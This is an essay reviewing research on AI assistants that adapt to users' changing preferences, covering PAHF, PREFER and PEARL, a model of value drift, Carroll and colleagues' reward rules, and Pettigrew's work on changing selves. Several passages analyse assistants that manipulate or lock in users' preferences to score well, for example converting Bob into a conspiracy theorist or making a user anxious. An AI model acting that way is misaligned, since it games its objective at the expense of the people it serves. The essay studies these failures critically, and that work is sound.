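*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called PAHF that keeps short written notes on each user's preferences. If a request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks before acting. If it gets something wrong, the user corrects it. When a correction concerns an existing note, the assistant rewrites that note, so recent feedback usually prevails.

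In the tests, language models played 40 users of a household robot and 20 online shoppers. After the assistant had learned their tastes, the researchers gave every user new tastes and let the assistant learn again. The table shows the percentage of new tasks that each version of the assistant then completed correctly using its notes, without further feedback.

| Version | Robot, original tastes | Robot, new tastes | Shopping, original tastes | Shopping, new tastes |
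|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Does both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After the robot users' tastes changed, the version that only asked questions did worse than the one with no memory. Its old notes made every request look clear, so it stopped asking. This didn't happen in shopping, where the same version improved but still did worse than the versions that learned from corrections. The "no memory" scores suggest that the second robot test was easier than the first, so it is safer to compare versions within a column.

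Liang and colleagues also prove that an assistant that updates after its first mistake makes at most about one mistake per change of taste, as long as requests are otherwise clear. The proof assumes that each correction reveals the right action. People as inconsistent as the kidney participants would sometimes change a note that was already right, and the assistant would then follow the wrong preference until they corrected it again.

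Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, tested a system that summarises product reviews for each user. It sorts sentences from the reviews into ten themes and estimates how much weight the user gives to each theme. After the user rates a summary, it multiplies its estimate for theme $k$ by

$$e^{\eta (f-b) z_k}$$

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here $f$ is the rating, $b$ is a running average of the user's earlier ratings, $z_k$ is the share of the summary devoted to the theme, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. A better rating than usual therefore raises the weights of the themes that the summary emphasised.

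With stable simulated preferences, the system scored 0.398 over the last 20 of 100 rounds, while a version that never updated scored 0.101. A summary that covered all ten themes equally would score 0. Roy and colleagues then gradually moved a simulated user's interest from one theme to another, and the system's estimates lagged behind the change. A version that used some randomness in choosing sentences recovered well, but one that always picked the highest-scoring sentences recovered only weakly. They plot the recovery but don't give figures for it.

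The weak recovery is a form of *preference lock-in*, in which a system keeps a person's preferences, or its own record of them, from changing. The user's interest had moved, but the system rarely showed the new theme, so it got little feedback about it. The update rule may also make later changes harder to track, since $\eta$ shrinks with every round. A shrinking $\eta$ suits a user with stable tastes and noisy ratings, but a change in the second year would alter the estimate more slowly than the same change in the first week.

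The gains were much smaller when the feedback didn't come from the system's own model of the ten themes. When the language model GPT-5-mini played the users, updating raised the average rating by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate study, 61 people preferred summaries written for a particular viewing situation over generic ones 69.9% of the time. This result supports personalisation, but the study didn't test whether the system could follow a change.

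PEARL, which Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, introduce, chooses which of several chatbots' answers to show a user. A small neural network predicts the user's rating of each answer and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. In similar systems, that uncertainty only shrinks as ratings accumulate. PEARL increases it again for the kind of answer that has just received a surprising rating, and leaves its other estimates alone. It also keeps a running average of its errors for each user, $\varepsilon$, and picks the answer with the highest

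$$\text{predicted rating} + 4 \times \varepsilon \times \text{uncertainty}$$

It therefore experiments more with users it has been predicting badly.

The test drew on a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. To simulate a change of mind, the researchers reversed all the ratings of some users, so their favourite answers became their least favourite. The table shows the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data.

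| Users with reversed ratings | Never updates | Updates, always picks the predicted best | PEARL | Picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.664 | **0.684** | 0.681 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.604 | 0.631 | **0.651** | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.541 | 0.601 | **0.641** | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.480 | 0.621 | **0.667** | 0.537 |

When most users had changed, a system that never updated did worse than picking at random. Discarding old data indiscriminately hardly helped. When half the users had reversed their preferences, methods that kept only the most recent 200 to 1,000 observations scored between 0.544 and 0.560, barely better than chance.

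PEARL recovered slowly. When 50% of users had changed, its score was 0.544 after one pass, 0.574 after five and 0.641 after ten. After the first pass, it was not significantly ahead of the simpler system that always picked the predicted best answer. It was slightly behind that system when 25% of users had changed, and clearly ahead only when 75% had. Real users wouldn't rate the same answers ten times while the system adapted.

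The test also doesn't show how well PEARL keeps the preferences that a person still has, because the simulation reverses all of the affected users' preferences. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy base PEARL on the argument that people usually change only some of their preferences, as when someone starts to want longer answers but still wants accurate ones.

PEARL doesn't distinguish noise from a change of mind, though it does allow for how predictable each user is. A rating counts as surprising only if the error is larger than that user's running average, so the error must be larger for an erratic user. Even so, the rule triggered on about 40% of interactions, and many of these were probably ordinary variation. PEARL at least responds cautiously, by lowering its certainty and trying other answers before it settles on a new model of the user.

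In all three projects, the researchers decided when and how preferences would change, and nothing the assistant did could alter them. This is a common way to test adaptation because it gives a known right answer, but it can't show whether an assistant influences the preferences it tracks. An assistant that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist and quickly noticed the change would appear to track his preferences very well.

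### When the record pulls people back

The simulations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* do let the assistant influence its user. Social conditions favour certain values, $E$, which move over time. The user holds values $V$, and the assistant keeps a record of them, $M$, as a running average:

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the latest reading. Leaving out friends and random variation, the user's values change by

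$$V_{t+1} - V_t = \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t)$$

The first term represents the assistant, which acts on an older picture of the user and pulls them back towards it. The second term is the user's own adaptation to new conditions. The paper calls $\alpha$ "alignment strength", although in these equations it measures influence.

If $E$ moves at a steady speed, the user ends up behind it by

$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w} \text{ steps}$$

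With the paper's default values ($\alpha = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $w = 0.05$), the user is 40 steps behind. The lag would be 20 steps without the assistant's pull, 22 if the assistant used only the latest reading, and about 27 with the 28% weight that suited noisy answers above. If the assistant's estimate draws people towards it, averaging slows their adaptation. The error formula leaves out this effect.

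Sudden changes gave a similar result. In the simulations, people took longer to regain 90% of their earlier welfare after conditions shifted when the assistant's pull was stronger, and recovery times rose sharply when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ below 0.1. After an extreme shift, people with a strongly pulling assistant remained stuck with outdated values. They also kept using the assistant, because they judged it by whether its record matched their own values, and both were out of date together.

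The effect can spread to the whole society. In one version of the model, institutions follow people's average values, so when those values change more slowly, institutions do too. If institutions adjust as fast as people do and the other defaults stay the same, norms move at a third of the speed that outside conditions alone would produce, compared with half without the assistant's pull.

The paper proposes weakening the assistant's pull on the user whenever the user's values are far from those that conditions favour. This wasn't enough by itself, because the assistant's record stayed near the old values and pulled the user back later. The system worked better when it also gave more weight to recent readings during the change. But the assistant would have to know which values the new conditions favour, and it would treat any departure from them as a failure to keep up, so it couldn't distinguish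 someone who resisted a bad new norm for good reasons from someone who was slow to adapt.

The model also comes close to assuming its main conclusion. In the model, moving towards the new norm always improves people's lives, and the world changes steadily, so a record of the past can only hold people back. A weaker pull is therefore always better. The model is more useful for showing how the pull and the speed of updating interact. The paper adds that very fast updating might make a system swing back and forth. This is a real risk if people answer as inconsistently as they did about the kidneys.

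### Judging preferences over a period

Stuart Armstrong gives a different reason not to rely on a single reading. Suppose someone wants apples today and expects to want them tomorrow, but will be bored with them by then and want oranges. If an assistant asks today what they will want tomorrow, even an honest and careful answer will be wrong. Armstrong considers this a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time. In theory, a single reading could be enough if it included a more general wish, such as to follow one's tastes as they change.

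Re-reading solves the problem if the assistant can ask just before it hands over the fruit, but not if it has to shop in advance. Suppose someone wants apples on weekdays and oranges at weekends, and each evening the assistant reads what they want and buys fruit for the next day. If it uses the latest reading, it will be wrong every Saturday and every Monday. If it follows the majority of the last five readings, it will buy apples every day and be wrong all weekend. A dated record would show the pattern within a few weeks. Armstrong's argument therefore supports learning how preferences vary over time rather than averaging them.

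Averaging new readings with earlier ones works less well when a change is abrupt and sincere. Suppose Tom visits an abattoir on Tuesday and decides that evening to stop eating meat. His score for a meat dinner drops from +1 to −1. An assistant that uses the latest reading serves him vegetables on Wednesday. One that gives each new reading a weight of 28% estimates his score at 0.44 after the first new reading and 0.04 after the second, so it serves him meat on Wednesday and Thursday. An assistant that predicts each Wednesday from earlier Wednesdays could keep serving him meat for weeks.

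Tom can shorten this by saying that he has given up meat. One more dinner choice could be a passing mood, but once he says so, the assistant knows that his earlier choices no longer count and can drop them without forgetting that he dislikes mushrooms. If he hasn't said anything, the assistant can ask. PAHF's "asks before acting" version failed here because it asked only when its notes left a request unclear. An unexpected choice is also a good reason to ask.

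Even a sincere change may not last, and Tom may be eating bacon again by Sunday. The assistant can serve him vegetarian dinners straight away, since a few of them will do him no harm if he changes his mind. It should wait longer before throwing out the meat in his freezer.

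## Derek the reluctant poet: comparison with other rules

Tom's assistant had no part in his decision to give up meat. In Derek's case, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, getting what he wanted would change his mind. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would be averse to being one.

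In the model, Derek either is or isn't a poet, and he either longs for poetry or dislikes it. He starts as a non-poet who longs for it. Each morning his assistant reads his preferences, then encourages him or does nothing. If it encourages him, by evening he is a poet who dislikes poetry. The best policies that Carroll and colleagues list imply that a day without encouragement returns him to where he started. Carroll and colleagues score each step as an unhappy poet at −10. The other numbers here are invented. When Derek longs for poetry, he scores an evening as a poet at 10. He scores an evening as a non-poet at 0, whether he longs for poetry or dislikes it.

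| Plan for seven days | Each evening scored by that morning's preferences | Every evening scored by ambitious Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Never encourage him | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage him every day | 10 − 60 = −50 | **70** |
| Encourage him on the first, third, fifth and seventh days | **40** | 40 |

The summed design uses the middle column, so it chooses the last plan. The re-reading planner uses the right-hand column on the first morning and plans to encourage him all week. The next morning it reads that he dislikes poetry, which makes a week of poetry worth −70, so it leaves him alone. He gives up poetry, and the following morning the planner starts encouraging him again. The one-step design follows the same schedule, because encouragement scores 10 on ambitious mornings and −10 on unhappy ones. All three designs therefore push Derek in and out of poetry on alternate days, so that every evening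 he has what he wanted that morning but no longer wants it.

In von Weizsäcker's terms, Derek's preferences are anti-adaptive, like those of the man who sold his piano and bought another. A real Derek would probably learn from his first attempts, but in the model, his original ambition returns unchanged. An assistant that checked whether it was about to return someone to an option they had just left would also detect the problem on the third morning.

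Carroll and colleagues reach a different verdict on the summed design, which they say leaves Derek alone. The difference seems to be in the timing. Their formula, $R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, can be used to rate either Derek's life before the action or his life after it. Their verdicts fit the first option, in which Derek scores the life he wakes up to by the preferences he wakes up with. Only unhappy Derek ever wakes up as a poet, so poetry always scores −10 and the best total is 0. This version has a lag of zero, which let a system gain by changing the standard in the earlier examples. Here it protects Derek, because he only scores poetry by the preferences he has while living as a poet.

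The planner pushes Derek into and out of being a poet under either timing, since ambitious Derek wants to wake up as a poet tomorrow. Carroll and colleagues list its policy as encouraging him when he is ambitious and doing nothing when he is unhappy. With the lag at zero, the one-step design scores both actions equally, because today's encouragement can't affect the life he woke up to.

### Six other rules

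Carroll and colleagues compare six rules besides the summed and one-step designs. In the table, $r_t(\theta)$ is $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, the score of step $t$ under preferences $\theta$. Every rule except ParetoUD maximises the expected value of its formula; ParetoUD sets conditions instead.

| Rule | Formula | Purpose | What it does with Derek | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_0)$ | Remove any gain from softening the standard | Encourages him every day | Can lock in old preferences, or change them and leave the person miserable |
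| Final reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_H)$ | Use hindsight, which is often wiser | Encourages him until the last day, then stops | Rewards almost any influence that leaves the person approving |
| Natural-shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, r_t(\theta)$ | Follow the changes that would have happened without the AI | Encourages him every day | Cannot aim at improvements on those changes, and may still influence people |
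| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_t)$, if $\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ | Serve present wishes while forbidding influence | Leaves him alone | Forbids good influence too |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta^*)$ | Serve the preferences that the designers consider correct | Depends on which Derek they choose | Somebody has to choose |
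| ParetoUD | $EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$ for every reachable $\theta$, with ties broken as described below | Act only where all the person's possible preferences approve | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing |

Final reward produces the oddest plan. The AI encourages Derek for six days and stops on the seventh, so that he longs for poetry again when he judges the week. He then scores the six evenings at 60, although he disliked poetry on every one of them.

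Privileged reward covers proposals such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's from 2004, in which an AI would serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues don't object to this rule if the designers choose well. The designers of Derek's AI would have to choose between his ambition and his experience of the life.

Carroll and colleagues mark encouragement as undesirable but grant that readers may disagree. One argument for encouragement is that Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him less happy, and a friend who never encouraged him might leave him with a lifelong regret. Inaction also looks harmless partly because the example above assigns no penalty to his longing. If each morning of unmet ambition scored below −10, the summed design would encourage him even with a lag of zero.

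### How first preferences can bring about their own replacement

A system that judges everything by Derek's first preferences can still change them, because those preferences score what happens in his life, and what he wants most comes with a change of mind. Initial reward counts the poetry but not his later aversion to it. Carroll and colleagues point out that nothing limits the damage. If unhappy Derek scored each day at −1,000 instead of −10, the assistant would still encourage him, because those later scores never enter its total.

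In another example, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, an outcome he scores at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His assistant can raise his target by making him anxious about dehydration. By his first preferences, the best plan is to frighten him into aiming for three, since he will then drink two and the score will rise to 0. By his new preferences, the same two units score −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target.

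The rule can also keep people's preferences from changing. In the soup game from Bob's section, suppose the cook enjoys only carrying plates, but delivering one onion would make them enjoy both jobs equally. They would then choose to carry fewer plates, which scores worse by their initial preferences. A robot maximising initial reward therefore has reason to block the cook from putting an onion in the pot, even when doing so is on their way and would help the soup.

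Natural-shifts reward has the same problem in Derek's case. If the assistant did nothing, Derek would stay ambitious, so his natural preferences at every step are the ones he started with. The formula then reduces to initial reward and ignores the preferences he has as an unhappy poet, because he would not have developed them without the assistant.

### Does reading again undo the lock-in?

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the video service first reads his preferences. Under initial reward, the service shows him conspiracy videos forever. If a chance event returns him to his natural preferences, the service turns him back into a conspiracy theorist, against his current wishes. The re-reading planner plans in the same way but reads his preferences again at every step, so it would follow his new preferences.

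| What happens | One reading, kept for good | A new reading at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and chance changes him back | Converts him again | Leaves him alone |
| Bob starts with natural preferences and his friends convert him | Stops the videos, which returns him to his natural preferences | Shows him videos and keeps him converted |
| Diana starts out energised and becomes tired | Nudges her to exercise | Leaves her on the couch |
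| Derek starts out ambitious and becomes an unhappy poet | Keeps encouraging him | Lets him stop, then encourages him again |

Re-reading therefore frees people from an outdated record, but not from a state of mind that the system keeps renewing. At every reading, converted Bob tells the system that he wants to stay as he is. Carroll and colleagues warn that people who have been locked in may do this, so even periodic retraining may not be enough.

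How long Bob waits depends on how often the service reads his preferences. Suppose he has a 1% chance each day of returning to his natural preferences despite the videos. A service that reads his preferences daily will detect the change at once and stop, so he waits 100 days on average. A service that reads them every 30 days will usually miss the change and convert him back the following day. It stops only if a reading falls on a day when he has his natural preferences, which takes about 3,000 days (eight years) on average, even though a single evening without the videos would also have restored them.

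Reading preferences frequently is thus better than reading them once, at least for changes that begin outside the system. The drawback, shown in the second row of the table, is that the planner won't rescue Bob from his friends, whereas a planner using a fixed reading would have.

### Giving every possible self a veto

ParetoUD takes its name from two conditions. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among these policies, the rule picks one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other one of them is better by one set of preferences without being worse by another.

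Neither condition compares one self's points with another's, so ParetoUD would do nothing in the earlier example where both of a person's selves preferred inaction by 5 points but the summed design chose influence.

The rule can also permit influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The assistant can persuade Taylor to do either. Once in either job, Taylor would prefer it to the other, but every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst. The rule permits either kind of persuasion but doesn't determine which to use. Carroll and colleagues suggest that methods for making fair group decisions might settle such ties.

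Few cases work out this well. Natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy videos, tired Diana vetoes the nudges and unhappy Derek vetoes the encouragement, so inaction is the only permitted policy in all three cases. A person addicted to heroin could also veto their own treatment. Carroll and colleagues say that if a system has no action that everyone approves of, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it. This is good advice for a video service that offers only conspiracy theories, but it is less helpful for a clinic.

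A further problem is that *reachable* covers any preferences that some policy has a chance of producing, so the more an assistant could change someone, the more selves have a veto. If Maya's assistant could put her off vegetables by showing her enough pictures of slugs, then a Maya who hates vegetables is reachable, and her veto stops the assistant from planting the garden, even if it has no intention of showing her the pictures. A highly persuasive assistant could probably turn people against almost anything, so this rule would leave it with almost nothing to do. Designers could count only the selves likely to result from the assistant's plan, but then unhappy Derek could veto only plans likely to create him, and the designers would have to decide how likely a self must be to count.

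### Weighing past, present and future selves

A veto gives one dissenting self complete control. Philosophers have considered giving each self a share instead. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks how a person should decide when their values have changed or will change, and defends taking a weighted average. In a blog post of the same name, Pettigrew describes the person as a collective of selves with different values. In a simple form, the value of an outcome $o$ is

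$$U(o) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(o), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

where $u_i$ is how self $i$ values the outcome and $w_i$ is that self's weight.

The one-step rule is an extreme case that gives a weight of 1 to the self who exists just before the action and 0 to every other self. Initial reward gives all the weight to the first self, and final reward gives it all to the last. The summed design gives each self full control over one step and no influence over the other steps.

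With intermediate weights, the answer for Derek depends on the balance. If ambitious Derek has weight $w$, an evening as a poet is worth

$$10w - 10(1 - w) = 20w - 10$$

so the assistant should encourage him only if $w$ is more than ½. If ambitious Derek scored poetry at 30 instead of 10, a weight above ¼ would be enough. The weights therefore mean little until somebody puts the two selves' scores on a common scale, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether that is possible.

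The best argument for giving the present self all the weight is that people have authority over their own lives. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band and cared above all about the emotional side of life. She has since given up that wish and the values behind it, and is now committed to particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. If an assistant weighted each set of values by how long she had held it, it might favour the band. But accepting the invitation on her behalf would overrule what she clearly wants now in favour of what she used to want.

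Giving weight to later selves can also go wrong. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can eliminate by waiting three months. But if she conceives now, she will most likely love that particular child so much that she won't wish she had waited. Her future approval, though easy to predict, seems a terrible reason not to wait.

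For an AI system, the original argument for the rule also applies. If the system gives any weight to a future self that its action will create, it has a reason to create one that is easy to please. A persuasive assistant might choose which future self a person becomes, whereas a person weighing their own future selves may influence them a little.

However, the present self can spend resources that belong to a person's other selves. In Pettigrew's example, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month and receive a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't at that age. The planner may well accept the offer because it scores the future by Erik's current preferences. It will read his preferences at ninety only long after the money has been spent.

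The rule handles both binding and non-binding commitments badly. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity after he retires, knowing that by then he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Going by his preferences today, the planner signs, and retired Fernando has to live with it. Had he made an ordinary promise instead, the planner would drop it as soon as his preferences changed, however much he had wanted to be held to it. Because the rule gives each self authority over whatever earlier selves have left open, it has the unfortunate effect of encouraging people who want lasting influence to make their decisions irreversible.

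The fact that someone will regret following her present wishes doesn't always show that she should ignore them. Pettigrew's Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same and she would wish she had. An assistant can't spare her regret either way. Erik's case is different because declining the trip would spare his older self something he dislikes, and he would lose little now.

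This suggests giving the present self full authority over choices that later selves can undo, and less over choices whose harms they will have to bear. The assistant could use its best estimate of what Erik would want at ninety without its influence, as natural-shifts reward does, so that it isn't rewarded for reshaping him. It would then decline the trip. This method doesn't help Derek, who is unhappy only because of the assistant.

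### Wanting to have different preferences

So far the selves have disagreed only about how to live, but people also have preferences about their own preferences. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time. But he would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity slightly more, as his friend Gail does, and he is sure that spending more time with Gail would have that effect.

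Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a DR-MDP can represent such a wish only implicitly. Its reward function, $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, scores what happens in the world and has no place for the preferences that result. A designer can raise the score of an evening with Gail, but that doesn't record whether Giang wants the company or the change in himself. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes in preferences directly, which would mean using

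$$R_\theta(s, a, s', \theta')$$

where $\theta'$ stands for the person's preferences after the action.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Giang scores an evening of jokes at −2 and a small shift towards Gail's outlook at 3. If the original kind of score recorded only his view of the jokes, he would stay at home. The extended score gives the evening a total of 1, so even the one-step design would arrange it. The extra term could also distinguish Bob from Diana, whose scores are otherwise the same. Natural Bob presumably dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, while Diana may be tired of never wanting to exercise.

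For Derek, the answer would depend on what he thinks of his coming aversion. If he scores turning against poetry at −15, becoming a poet is worth 10 − 15 = −5 and the assistant leaves him alone. If he accepts unhappiness as part of pursuing his ambition, the penalty is 0 and the assistant encourages him. Unhappy Derek's −10 also leaves out how he feels about his aversion. He may want to give up poetry, or he may want to love it again, in which case the assistant should help him enjoy writing rather than stop.

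Scoring future preferences also brings back the extra reasons for influence seen in Maya's case, and these higher-level wishes can themselves change. Giang wants to become a little more frivolous, but after a year with Gail he may want to be more frivolous than Gail. He can guard against this by naming Gail's present outlook as the limit, as long as the assistant keeps consulting that first answer after his most recently measured preferences have moved past it.
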